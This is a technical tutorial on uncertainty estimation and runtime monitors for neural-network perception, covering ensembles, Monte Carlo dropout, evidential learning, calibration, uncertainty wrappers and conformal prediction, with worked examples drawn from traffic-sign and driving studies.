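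The brightness figures can also support the reply. Suppose that misreading a sign is ten times as bad as handing over to the driver. At the second level of brightness, the network is right about 80% of the time, so accepting 100 pictures leads to about 20 errors, which are as bad as 200 handovers. Rejecting all 100 leads to only 100 handovers, so rejection is the better policy even though about 80 of the rejections are false alarms. Under the same assumption, rejection is better whenever accuracy is below 90%.

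This calculation requires a figure for the accuracy, and none exists for conditions that the developers never tested. The precautionary reply is to assume a low figure until someone has measured it. That is reasonable at the edge of the ODD, where the assurance argument ends, but harder to defend for unfamiliar inputs inside the ODD, where the developers have claimed that the system works. A car that hands over control at every unusual billboard may be more dangerous than one that reads the road signs beside it. Inside the ODD, the developers can often collect or simulate the unfamiliar condition and measure the accuracy, as Vardal and colleagues did with haze and blur, instead of assuming a low figure.

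Precaution also does not address errors on familiar inputs. In the example with 2,000 pictures, the perfect detector missed all 63 errors on ordinary pictures, and a stricter boundary would catch them only by rejecting ordinary pictures too.

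## Epistemic uncertainty and its monitors

A monitor that compares inputs with the training data misses every error the model makes on a familiar input. Monitors for epistemic uncertainty can catch some of those errors because they take the model into account as well as the input. Most run several models on the same input and measure how much their outputs differ.

A small example shows why the differences can reveal missing data. Suppose the training data are three points, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Every curve of the form

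*f*(*x*) = *x* + *c* · *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)

passes through all three, because the added product is zero at 0, 1 and 2. With *c* = 0 the curve is a straight line, and with *c* = 0.1 it bends slightly. At *x* = 1.5, between two data points, the two curves give 1.5 and 1.46. At *x* = 4, far from the data, they give 4 and 6.4. An engineer who had only one of the curves would have no sign that its value at 4 was a guess.

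Neural networks have the same freedom, with millions of parameters instead of one. Networks that fit the same photographs equally well tend to agree on similar photographs but may disagree on others. If an engineer considers only straight lines, however, just one fits the three points, so there is no other line to compare it with.

### Splitting an ensemble's entropy

For a classifier, the usual measure of disagreement is based on entropy. Let *M* networks output the probability distributions *p*₁ to *p*ₘ for the same picture, and let *p̄* be their average. Then

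*H*(*p̄*) = average of *H*(*p*₁), …, *H*(*p*ₘ) + *I*.

The last term, *I*, is the mutual information, which is zero when all the members output the same distribution and grows as their outputs differ more. Hüllermeier (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, follows Malinin and Gales in interpreting the left side as total uncertainty, the average entropy of the members as aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

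Here are three results for two members and two possible answers, "stop" and "no entry":

| Probabilities of "stop" | Total entropy (bits) | Average of the members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

In the second row, the averaged probability is 0.5, which gives a total of 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.53 bits come from disagreement among the members.

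A monitor that rejected every prediction with more than 0.3 bits of mutual information would reject the second prediction and accept the first, although the first is no better than a coin toss. The first prediction's low epistemic score may be right, because more training data might not help with that picture, but a car should reject both predictions.

Hüllermeier points out that mutual information measures conflict between the candidate distributions rather than ignorance. Two networks that had never seen anything like the picture might both output 0.5, and their score would be zero. (Researchers also dispute whether the two parts of the entropy can be separated in this way at all.)

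### Where the several answers come from

Developers build a deep ensemble by training the same network design several times on the same data, each time from different random starting values. In operation, every member processes each picture, so five members need about five times the computing and storage of one. The method assumes that different starting values lead to different solutions wherever the data allow more than one. According to *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025), one explanation for ensembles' success is that their members' errors are less correlated than those of Monte Carlo dropout, the main alternative.

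Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen neurons to zero so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. Developers normally switch it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same picture through the network perhaps 20 times, with different neurons set to zero each time. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani argued that these passes approximate a sample of models from a Bayesian calculation.

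The spread of the answers depends heavily on the dropout rate, the probability that a neuron is switched off. Suppose a network's output is the sum of 100 contributions of 0.1 each, and the network scales up the surviving contributions to keep the average output at 10. The standard deviation of the output is 0.23 at a dropout rate of 5% and 0.5 at 20%. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as data accumulate, but training on ten times as many pictures would leave both standard deviations unchanged unless it changed the weights.

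*Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) attributes Monte Carlo dropout's poor calibration relative to ensembles largely to this dependence. One remedy is a variant that learns the dropout rate during training. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes the method as a coarse approximation that often underestimates epistemic uncertainty, and *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories* (2025) cites an argument that the method isn't approximate Bayesian inference.

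A Bayesian neural network treats every weight as uncertain. The developers choose a prior, a distribution over the weights *θ* before any data, and Bayes' rule updates it with the training data *D*:

*p*(*θ* | *D*) = *p*(*D* | *θ*) · *p*(*θ*) / *p*(*D*).

The denominator in Bayes' rule is an integral over every possible setting of the weights, which nobody can compute for a large network, so the distribution over weights has to be approximated. One method learns a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, which doubles the number of stored values. Another, the Laplace approximation, starts from an ordinary trained network and fits a bell curve around its weights, wide where changing a weight hardly affects the error and narrow where it affects the error strongly. For 25 million weights, fully describing how they vary together would take about 600 trillion entries, so engineers keep only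 some of them. In operation, the system usually draws several sets of weights from the approximate distribution and runs the network with each.

*Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) criticizes Bayesian methods for relying on a prior as well as for the computation they require. Developers have to choose the prior even when they know nothing about the problem, and a bad choice can bias the results for a long time.

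Single-pass methods avoid repeated runs. Some compare the picture's features with those of the training pictures, much as distance monitors for domain uncertainty do. Evidential learning instead trains the network to output a distribution over probabilities, typically as one positive number for each class. For two classes, the outputs (2, 2) and (200, 200) both give "stop" an average probability of 0.5. The standard deviation is 0.22 in the first case and 0.025 in the second, so the first output represents little evidence and the second represents good evidence for an even split. The method relies on the disputed assumption that training can teach a network to output small numbers when it has little evidence.

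### Road signs in 2021

Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, tested uncertainty scores as runtime monitors on four image datasets. They compared the softmax scores of a single network with Monte Carlo dropout and with ensembles of up to 50 networks. One dataset contained European traffic signs from several sources, with many poor-quality images.

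Developers can't know in advance which errors will occur in operation, so Weiss and Tonella set the thresholds using false alarms alone. They chose the threshold at which the monitor would reject a fixed share, such as 1% or 10%, of the correct predictions on held-out pictures.

The classifiers were right on about 81% of the traffic signs. Weiss and Tonella report the share of pictures that each monitor accepted and the accuracy on those pictures, so we can calculate how many errors it caught. For example, the softmax monitor with a 1% target accepted 89% of the pictures, and 90% of those predictions were correct. It therefore missed errors on 8.9% of all pictures. The classifier got 19% of all pictures wrong, so the monitor caught about 53% of the errors. The last two columns are approximate because the published figures have only two digits.

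| Monitor | False-alarm target | Pictures accepted | Accuracy when accepted | Errors caught | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax score | 1% | 89% | 90% | 53% | 1% |
| Dropout, mutual information | 1% | 88% | 90% | 54% | 2% |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 1% | 84% | 94% | 73% | 3% |
| Highest softmax score | 10% | 75% | 97% | 88% | 10% |
| Dropout, mutual information | 10% | 70% | 98% | 93% | 15% |
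| Ensemble, mutual information | 10% | 69% | 98% | 93% | 17% |

Weiss and Tonella's own ranking of eleven monitors on traffic signs put the softmax score first on average and the ensemble's mutual information tied for last, although the ensemble looks clearly better at the strict target in the figures above. The ranking gives equal weight to the accuracy on accepted pictures and the share of pictures accepted. At the 10% target, the ensemble misses roughly 140 errors in 10,000 pictures, compared with 230 for the softmax score, but it also rejects about 500 more correct predictions. Which monitor is better therefore depends on how burdensome the fallback is.

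No monitor was best on every collection. Ensembles did best overall on the three collections for which Weiss and Tonella trained their own networks, and plain softmax scores beat Monte Carlo dropout. Every monitor at least matched the accuracy of the unmonitored model.

The false-alarm targets did not hold when conditions changed. On artificially degraded pictures of handwritten digits, accuracy fell to 74%. The softmax monitor with a 10% target accepted only 48% of the pictures, and the classifier was right on 96% of those. The monitor caught about 93% of the errors but also rejected about 38% of the correct predictions, nearly four times the target.

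### Steering a simulated car

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout on driving rather than on single pictures. They trained networks to steer using more than 32,000 images of sunny roads, then ran both methods on images from simulated drives that included 265 failures, in which the car left the road. Some of these drives took place in rain, snow, fog or darkness. In others the weather was sunny, but the network steering the car had deliberate faults, such as too little training.

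The uncertainty score was the spread of the predicted steering angles, and the monitor kept the highest score in each window of driving. Grewal and colleagues fitted a distribution to the scores from normal sunny drives and set the threshold at the value that a chosen share of windows would exceed. For the ensembles, that share was one in 1,000, which allows a false alarm about every 17 minutes of normal driving with one-second windows.

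| Monitor | Failures predicted | Alarms that were justified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 94% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 94% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 passes | 92% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| Autoencoder | 79% | 60% | 12.8 ms |

These rates are averages over warnings given one, two and three seconds before the failure. The ensemble of five predicted every failure one second ahead, but only 84% three seconds ahead. At the simulated speed of 30 miles an hour, the car covers about 13 metres in one second and 40 in three.

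In the drives in sunshine, the ensemble of five predicted 92% of the failures, compared with 57% for the autoencoder, which measures only how closely a picture resembles the training pictures.

However, the result may overstate how well the ensembles perform. The drives came from earlier studies, so the ensembles appear to have been scoring images from cars steered by other networks. Images from a car already drifting towards the verge may be unusual inputs for any well-trained steering network, whereas an ensemble that steers the car itself might share the mistake that caused the drift. Grewal and colleagues also describe counting false alarms on sunny drives, in which case an unnecessary alarm on a snowy but safe stretch would not count against the monitor.

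### What the 2026 comparisons found

The broadest recent comparison, by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) in *probly*, evaluated 23 methods. On ImageNet, they first rejected a growing share of each method's most uncertain predictions and averaged the accuracy on the rest. They then measured how well each method's epistemic score separated ordinary test photographs from photographs of textures and of plant and animal species outside the training data.

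| Method | Average accuracy after rejection | AUROC for unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.779 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.820 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.780 |
| Bayesian network | 0.930 | 0.778 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.821 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.828 |
| DDU (single pass, feature density) | 0.928 | 0.798 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.907 | 0.743 |
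| PostNet (evidential) | 0.879 | 0.564 |

The credal wrapper represents an ensemble's output as a set of probability distributions instead of an average. Manchingal and colleagues favour this kind of representation. Here it improves only slightly on an ordinary ensemble, and Hofman and colleagues conclude from the rejection test that how the ensemble is built matters more than how its output is represented.

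The ensemble's advantage in finding errors is also modest. Its average error after rejection is 6.5%, compared with 7.3% for the single network, and part of that difference arises because averaging several networks gives better predictions even before any are rejected. The advantage is larger for unfamiliar pictures, but it almost disappears when the unfamiliar categories look much like the known ones (0.783 against 0.777). On CIFAR-10, the ensemble raised the corresponding figure from 0.872 to 0.901. The gain may be larger there because the CIFAR-10 networks started from scratch and had more room to differ, while the ImageNet networks started from the same downloaded weights.

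Mutual information seems to be better than the highest softmax score at finding unfamiliar pictures, but worse at finding errors on familiar ones. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) reports this result on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. This makes sense, because errors on familiar pictures also come from ambiguity, which mutual information leaves out.

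Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, trained ensembles of five networks to recognise malignant nodules. The system referred an image to a radiologist if its mutual information was high or its predicted probability of malignancy was intermediate. For the remaining images, it recommended a biopsy when the probability was high and suggested not taking one when it was low.

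On 5,000 images, this policy sent 31% to the radiologist and suggested no biopsy for 443 (8.9%). Those 443 included 14 of the 3,574 malignant images (0.4%), so the suggestion was wrong in about 3% of the cases where it was made. The collection had far more malignant nodules than an ordinary clinic would see, which raises the 3% figure. Softmax scores ranked the errors better than mutual information did.

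Sadib and colleagues then applied the same networks and thresholds to 614 images from another collection. The AUROC for malignancy fell from 0.94 to 0.79, and the share sent to the radiologist rose to 84%. The policy withheld most suggestions when the networks became less reliable, but a hospital would get an automatic suggestion for only one image in six.

A mutual information score doesn't show how serious an error would be. In a severity-grading task, *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes nearly equal scores, 0.024 and 0.027, for grade 3 cases that the model graded 0 and grade 3 cases that it graded 2. The paper's remedy is to calculate how much each class contributes to the mutual information.

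### When the members share a mistake

Ensemble members have the same design and training data, so they can all be wrong in the same way. Jiménez and colleagues showed this with artificial data. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) reports the same effect in networks that predict how a car's bumper beam deforms in a crash.

An ensemble of ten networks had an average error of 2.9%, compared with 4.5% for a network with Monte Carlo dropout. But the ensemble's uncertainty bands contained the true result at only 42% of the time steps, because its members had learned nearly the same solution with the same bias. The bands from Monte Carlo dropout, with dropout rates learned during training, contained the true result at every time step. There were only five test simulations, and very wide bands can also achieve full coverage, so these results don't establish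 which method is better, but they do show that an ensemble can be more accurate and still provide a less reliable monitor.

Agreement can also grow with distance from the data. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Far enough from the data, such a network behaves like a straight line, so its scores keep growing and the softmax turns them into near certainty. Suppose that at some distance two members favour "stop" over "no entry" by 0.5 and 1.5. Their probabilities for "stop" are 0.62 and 0.82, and the mutual information is 0.035 bits. Ten times farther out, the score differences are 5 and 15, the probabilities are 0.993 and almost exactly 1, and the mutual information falls to 0.003 bits. If one member had leaned towards "no entry" instead, the mutual information would have approached 1 bit. The mutual information therefore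 depends on whether the members happen to lean the same way, which random starting values don't control.

Grewal and colleagues list several ways to make the members of an ensemble less alike, including different network designs, different training settings and bootstrapping, in which each member trains on its own random draw, with replacement, from the data. A bootstrap draw as large as the original set contains only about 63% of the distinct pictures, so the members differ more but each learns from less data. None of these methods helps if the whole dataset lacks snow or has the wrong label for a sign. A separate monitor for domain uncertainty can detect the snow, and label checks may find the error.

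### Several passes on a small computer

Manchingal and colleagues consider ensembles impractical for large models or real-time use because their computational demands rise in proportion to the number of members. Grewal and colleagues' timings look more encouraging, although their steering networks took up only 4.7 megabytes each and ran on an eight-core desktop processor. Even their ensemble of 50 needed 17.7 milliseconds per image, within the 33 milliseconds available when a camera takes 30 images a second.

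Suppose a larger network takes 20 milliseconds per pass on a car's computer. Five passes in sequence take 100 milliseconds, so the system can handle only ten images a second. At a motorway speed of 30 metres a second, the car travels 3 metres before the monitor produces a result, compared with 0.6 metres for a single pass. Running the passes in parallel would avoid the delay if the computer had enough spare capacity.

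Monte Carlo dropout saves storage but not necessarily time. *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories* found that it needed the least computation of three methods, but in Grewal and colleagues' test, 32 dropout passes took over five times as long as an ensemble of five models. Monte Carlo dropout has an advantage when developers must keep a network that already contains dropout, because they don't have to retrain it.

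The simplest way to reduce computation is to use fewer members. Weiss and Tonella found that about 20 samples did nearly as well as many more, for both ensembles and dropout. In the driving test, five members predicted as many failures as 50, although more of their alarms were false.

In a BatchEnsemble, the members of the ensemble share one large set of weights, and each has its own small set of multipliers. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) found that BatchEnsemble tied with deep ensembles on the Brier score after a shift in the data, on a small set of tabular problems. On ImageNet, it did worse than a single network in both of Hofman and colleagues' tests (0.912 and 0.761). Sharing weights may remove some of the variety among members that makes an ensemble useful.

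An engineer who switches to a method that needs less computation also has to set a new threshold. In the BatchEnsemble experiments, deep ensembles gave the highest epistemic scores on one shifted dataset, BatchEnsemble on another and Monte Carlo dropout on a third. In *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) recommend starting from the application's requirements and choosing a method that meets them. A factory might require, for instance, that fewer than one defective product in 10,000 leaves the plant.

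### The dispute over evidential learning

Evidential learning would solve the problem of heavy computation if one forward pass were enough to estimate a network's epistemic uncertainty. Critics object that the usual training losses don't reward accurate estimates of that uncertainty.

Suppose a network outputs a distribution over the probability of "stop", and training penalises the expected squared error. The network could state a probability of exactly 0.7, or it could give equal weight to 0.5 and 0.9, which also averages 0.7. If the sign is a stop sign, the loss is 0.3² = 0.09 for the first output and (0.5² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.13 for the second. If it isn't, the losses are 0.49 and 0.53. The second output's loss is 0.04 higher either way, which is the variance of its two values. A network can therefore always reduce its loss by replacing a spread of values with their mean, even if it has seen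 only two examples.

Developers try to prevent this by adding a penalty for moving away from a vague starting distribution. But for a single type of picture, the average loss with a fixed penalty depends only on the proportions of the labels. A network trained on ten examples, seven of them labelled as stop signs, therefore has the same best distribution, with the same spread, as one trained on 1,000 examples with 700 labelled as stop signs, although the second network should be far more certain. Hüllermeier reports a general proof that minimising losses of this kind cannot guarantee both that epistemic uncertainty falls as data accumulate and that it disappears with unlimited data.

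Evidential methods could still work as monitors, because a monitor only needs scores that are higher for worse predictions, even if they don't have the right meaning. The theorem doesn't rule that out. But the two evidential methods in the ImageNet table did worse than a single network's ordinary scores, which also take only one pass. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where their AUROCs for detecting clearly unfamiliar pictures were 0.890 and 0.887, against 0.912 for the single network. A third evidential method scored 0.220, so it usually rated familiar pictures as more uncertain than unfamiliar ones. Reversing its scores would have given 0.780, which suggests a problem with its training or settings more than a complete lack of information.

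The critics have a stake in the dispute. Hüllermeier also co-wrote the benchmark, and Manchingal and colleagues, who repeat the objection, promote a rival approach. This doesn't affect the arithmetic, but the benchmark results would be more convincing if a group that develops evidential methods had tuned those methods itself.

### Reducing the uncertainty after a rejection

Epistemic uncertainty is reducible in principle, but a monitor doesn't reduce it. In operation, the monitor can only reject a prediction or flag the picture for someone to label later. Developers reduce the uncertainty when they retrain the model with the labelled picture.

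Suppose that, for pictures of a certain type, one candidate model gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. With equal weights, the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If someone labels one such picture "stop", Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability it gave that label. After normalization, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the mutual information falls to 0.21 bits. After a second "stop" label, it falls to 0.03 bits. The average entropy of the models stays at 0.47 bits throughout because each model's prediction has that entropy. Without labels, the weights would stay equal even if the car drove past a thousand of these signs.

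Hofman and colleagues illustrate this process on a data stream whose inputs suddenly change. Their model learns from each example just after predicting it. Its epistemic score rises briefly at the change and falls again as it learns the new conditions, while the aleatoric score stays high. Unlike this model, the sign camera doesn't receive the correct answer after every prediction, so its epistemic score would stay high until the next software update, and the car would keep rejecting the same signs.

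Experiments in active learning, in which a model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next, give some reason for caution about preparing that update by labelling the rejected pictures. Hofman and colleagues used an artificial dataset with five classes and measured accuracy repeatedly as the labelled set grew. A deep ensemble averaged 78.3% when it chose examples by epistemic uncertainty and 85.7% when it chose by total uncertainty, while a single network with randomly chosen examples averaged 87.5%.

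On CIFAR-10, the ensemble averaged 84.3% with either kind of uncertainty, against 79.4% for the single network with random choices. Hofman and colleagues attribute most of that advantage to the ensemble's better predictions. They add that the problem may be a poor estimate of epistemic uncertainty, rather than the idea of using it. An operator could hedge by labelling a random sample of accepted pictures as well as the rejected ones. The random sample would contain some of the errors that the monitor never flags because all the members agreed on them.

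After retraining, the members may disagree about different pictures, so the developers also have to set the monitor's threshold again.

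## Aleatoric uncertainty and its monitors

Retraining doesn't reduce aleatoric uncertainty, because the input itself fits more than one answer. If a parked van hides all of a pedestrian except the feet, the image looks the same whether the person is about to step into the road or is waiting for someone. Blur from the car's motion can also make speed-limit signs for 30 and 80 look the same.

Labels can also vary while the input stays the same. In flow cytometry, a laboratory identifies blood cells from the light they scatter, and an operator sorts them by drawing boundaries on a plot. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) points out that the result depends on the operator. Different operators can give a cell near a boundary different labels, so no classifier can match them all.

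Another sensor can remove some aleatoric uncertainty, just as a map could supply the hidden digit of a speed limit. Suppose that 30% of the dark upright shapes in a car's night-time pictures are pedestrians and the rest are litter bins, and that the ordinary camera can't tell them apart. A thermal camera shows a warm shape for 95% of the pedestrians and 2% of the bins. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a shape is a pedestrian is then 0.95 if it is warm and 0.02 if it is cold. The entropy falls from 0.88 bits to an average of 0.19, whereas more training pictures from the ordinary camera would leave it at 0.88. The thermal camera wouldn't reveal the rest of the pedestrian behind the van, because the van blocks thermal radiation too.

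### Predicting a variance

For a regression task, such as estimating the distance to the car ahead, a network can output two numbers for each picture: a mean *f* and a variance σ². If the correct answer *y* follows a bell curve with that mean and variance, the negative logarithm of its probability density is, apart from a constant,

(*y* − *f*)²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ².

Training minimises the average of this loss. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) points out that this needs no uncertainty labels, because the network learns σ² from the same distances that it uses to learn *f*.

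Suppose the prediction is off by 2 metres. The loss then depends on σ² as follows:

| σ² | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | −0.69 | 7.31 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 1.39 | 1.51 |

A small variance makes the error term of the loss very large, and a large variance increases the logarithm term. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error, which is 4 here. For a group of pictures that the network can't tell apart, the best σ² is their average squared error.

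The balance fails if the network memorises its training answers. The first term is then zero, and the loss falls without limit as σ² shrinks. Developers therefore check the loss on held-out pictures and often set a minimum for σ².

The variance also affects how the network learns the mean. The correction to *f* is proportional to (*y* − *f*)/σ², so an error counts a quarter as much at σ² = 4 as at σ² = 1. The 2017 paper calls this learned loss attenuation. It reduces the influence of noisy examples, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that it also improves accuracy when a network estimates the distance of every pixel. But if a type of picture is hard to learn rather than noisy, a large early variance weakens the corrections needed to improve the prediction. The prediction may then stay inaccurate while the estimated variance treats the error as noise, much as in the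 artificial example of Jiménez and colleagues.

Some models use one σ for all inputs. *Towards Robust Object Detection* (2021) describes a version that balances several training tasks. A constant σ can't show which image is doubtful, so a monitor needs a variance that differs between images, like the one in *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021).

Engineers can test the variances by dividing each error on held-out pictures by its predicted σ, which gives what Sicking and colleagues call normalised residuals. If the bell curve and its variances are right, about 95% of these residuals lie between −2 and 2.

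*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) applies such variances in operation. Its network locates points on a runway, with an uncertainty for each, and the system rejects faulty outputs with a check adapted from satellite navigation. A satellite receiver that picks up more signals than it needs can test whether they are consistent. A runway has similar redundancy because its four corners give eight image coordinates, while an aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns. Suppose the best-fitting position puts a corner 3 pixels away from where the network located it. If σ is 0.5 pixels, the gap is six standard deviations and the system should reject the output, but if σ is 3 pixels, the gap is only one standard deviation, which is unremarkable.

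### Lopsided and multi-peaked answers

A bell curve is symmetric, but many quantities aren't. Stopping distances on a wet road, for instance, may cluster around 40 metres with a long tail of much larger values. For safety, the tail matters more than the mean, so a network can learn a quantile instead, such as the distance *q* that 90% of stops stay below. The loss is

0.9 × (*y* − *q*) if *y* is above *q*, and 0.1 × (*q* − *y*) if *y* is below it.

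Raising *q* by one centimetre lowers the loss by 0.9 for every answer above it and raises the loss by 0.1 for every answer below it. These changes balance when nine times as many answers lie below *q* as above, which makes *q* the 90% quantile. A network with two such outputs, for the 5% and 95% quantiles, gives an interval that should contain 90% of the answers.

Quantiles still describe some situations badly. Suppose half the pedestrians who stand at a kerb in a certain way are still there two seconds later, and the other half are 3 metres into the road. A network that outputs a mean and a standard deviation gives 1.5 metres for both, so the position it predicts as most likely is one where nobody ever is. The interval from the 5% to the 95% quantile runs from 0 to 3 metres and includes the same empty stretch. This hardly matters if the car is going to brake anyway, but if it plans a path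 around the pedestrian, avoiding the mean position wouldn't avoid either of the real ones.

A network can represent both positions by outputting a mixture, a weighted sum of several curves. UMAL, the model in Brando and colleagues' illustration, mixes asymmetric Laplace distributions, each corresponding to the quantile loss at one level. Brando and colleagues advise against assuming symmetry or a single peak without clear evidence that the assumption is harmless.

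### Calibrated class probabilities

A classifier's scores can already have several peaks, such as 0.5 for "30" and 0.5 for "80". The scores represent aleatoric uncertainty only if they are calibrated. A common fix for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides the pre-softmax scores by a number *T* that developers choose using held-out pictures. With two possible answers and *T* = 2, a probability of 0.98 becomes 0.875.

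When there are only two possible answers, this doesn't change the order of the pictures from most to least certain, so a monitor that rejects the least certain 10% rejects the same pictures as before. But the threshold now corresponds to a chance of error, so an engineer can set the monitor to reject every prediction with more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

Sicking and colleagues call the expected calibration error a widely used test. It groups predictions by their stated probability, measures the gap between that probability and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps. Suppose 600 predictions have an average stated probability of 0.95 and 90% are correct, while another 400 average 0.70 and 65% are correct. The gap is 0.05 in both groups, so the expected calibration error is 0.05.

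Scores can be accurate on average but wrong in some conditions. Suppose the sign camera gives a score of 0.9 to many pictures, 80% taken in daytime and 20% at night. If it is right on 95% of the daytime pictures and 70% of the night pictures, its overall accuracy is exactly 90%, and the test does not detect the problem. The error rate at night is 30%, three times the 10% implied by the score.

### The uncertainty wrapper

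*Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) proposed a wrapper outside the network that estimates the network's chance of error from measured conditions. The wrapper treats the finished classifier as a black box, so it works with any model.

*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how engineers produce these estimates. They first list quality factors, such as rain, darkness or dirt on the lens, and choose a way to measure each. For rain, this could be a rain sensor or a separate network that detects rain. They then run the classifier on labelled pictures and fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the factors, that separates conditions with many errors from conditions with few. Each path through the tree ends in a group of conditions, such as "light rain, daylight,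 clean lens".

Next, the engineers count the classifier's errors in each group, using fresh pictures that represent the intended conditions. Suppose the classifier makes 10 errors in 1,000 pictures from one group. The observed error rate is 1%. The wrapper uses a 95% upper bound on the true rate, as the rule of three does for a clean run. Here the bound is the value of *p* at which

P(10 or fewer errors in 1,000 pictures, given error rate *p*) = 0.05.

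The solution is about 1.7%. In operation, the wrapper measures the factors, finds the group and reports 1.7% as the prediction's uncertainty. A separate part estimates the chance that the car is outside its intended scope, for example from its GPS position.

The bound depends on the amount of data as well as the error rate. One error in 100 pictures is also a 1% error rate, but its 95% bound is about 4.7%. With 10 errors in 1,000, asking for 99.9% confidence instead of 95% raises the bound to 2.4%. Engineers may want the stricter level when there are many groups, because at 95% about one bound in twenty may be too low. Smaller groups describe the conditions more exactly but have looser bounds.

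Groß, Kläs and colleagues tested the method in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023). They used 1,307 series of pictures, each taken from a car approaching one German traffic sign, and added nine kinds of artificial degradation, including rain, haze, dirt and motion blur, in combinations based on German weather records and street locations. They calculated the bounds at 99.9% confidence, with at least 200 calibration pictures in every group. At that confidence level, a group of 200 pictures with no errors still has a bound of 3.4%.

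The classifier misread 7.9% of the pictures. A version of the wrapper that combined up to ten successive predictions for a sign gave its lowest error bound, 0.72%, to 66% of the cases. A car could therefore rely on most of the predictions much more than the overall error rate suggests.

The 99.9% figure is less secure than it looks because the calibration pictures were far from independent tests. They came from only 392 signs, each repeated 28 times with different artificial weather. But the combined wrapper's estimates showed no measurable overconfidence on 392 other signs with the same kind of artificial weather.

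Dividing cases into groups also makes the bounds jump where one group ends and the next begins. If the tree splits at a distance of 15 metres, pedestrians at 14.9 and 15.1 metres can get quite different bounds, although the pictures are nearly identical. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives on simulated pedestrians. Random forests, which average many trees, looked most promising, but all five were harder to interpret and slower to run than a single tree.

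Quality factors can also come from an input's surroundings. For the blood cells, Jöckel and colleagues used the share of similar cells in the same sample that had received the same prediction. Combining this share with a measure of how closely the cells cluster gave the best estimates for natural killer cells. The extra factors did not improve the estimates for B cells and T cells, which the classifier already identified well.

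The German specification DIN SPEC 92005, available since January 2024, lists requirements for uncertainty estimates and uses wrappers as an example of how to meet them (Fraunhofer IESE, *DIN SPEC 92005*). Kläs was deputy chairman of the group that wrote it.

### Conformal prediction

A wrapper gives one answer and a bound on the probability that the answer is wrong, while conformal prediction gives a set of answers that contains the correct one with probability at least 1 − α, for a chosen α.

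Suppose the developers of the sign camera want 90% coverage (α = 0.1) and have 99 labelled pictures that they didn't use in training. For each picture, they calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave the correct sign. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, because (1 − 0.1) × (99 + 1) = 90. If that score is 0.75, the set for a new picture includes every sign with a probability of at least 0.25. A picture with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for "30", "50" and "80" gets the set "30 or 50". A picture with 0.98 for "stop" gets "stop" alone.

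If the new picture and the other 99 are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, the new picture's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and in that case the set contains the correct sign. This holds even for a poor classifier, though its sets are larger.

The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration pictures. With 99 pictures in the set, a camera's coverage on future pictures varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, which falls to about 1 point with 999.

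Exchangeability is a strong requirement on the road. If the developers collected the calibration pictures in summer and the car drives in winter, new scores may tend to be higher than the calibration scores, and the guarantee no longer applies. Successive video frames aren't exchangeable with pictures of 99 different signs either.

Even when exchangeability holds, average coverage does not guarantee the same coverage for each kind of case. Suppose 95% of signs are clean and their sets contain the correct answer 92% of the time, while the rest are snow-covered and their sets contain it only 52% of the time. Overall coverage is still 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.52 = 90%.

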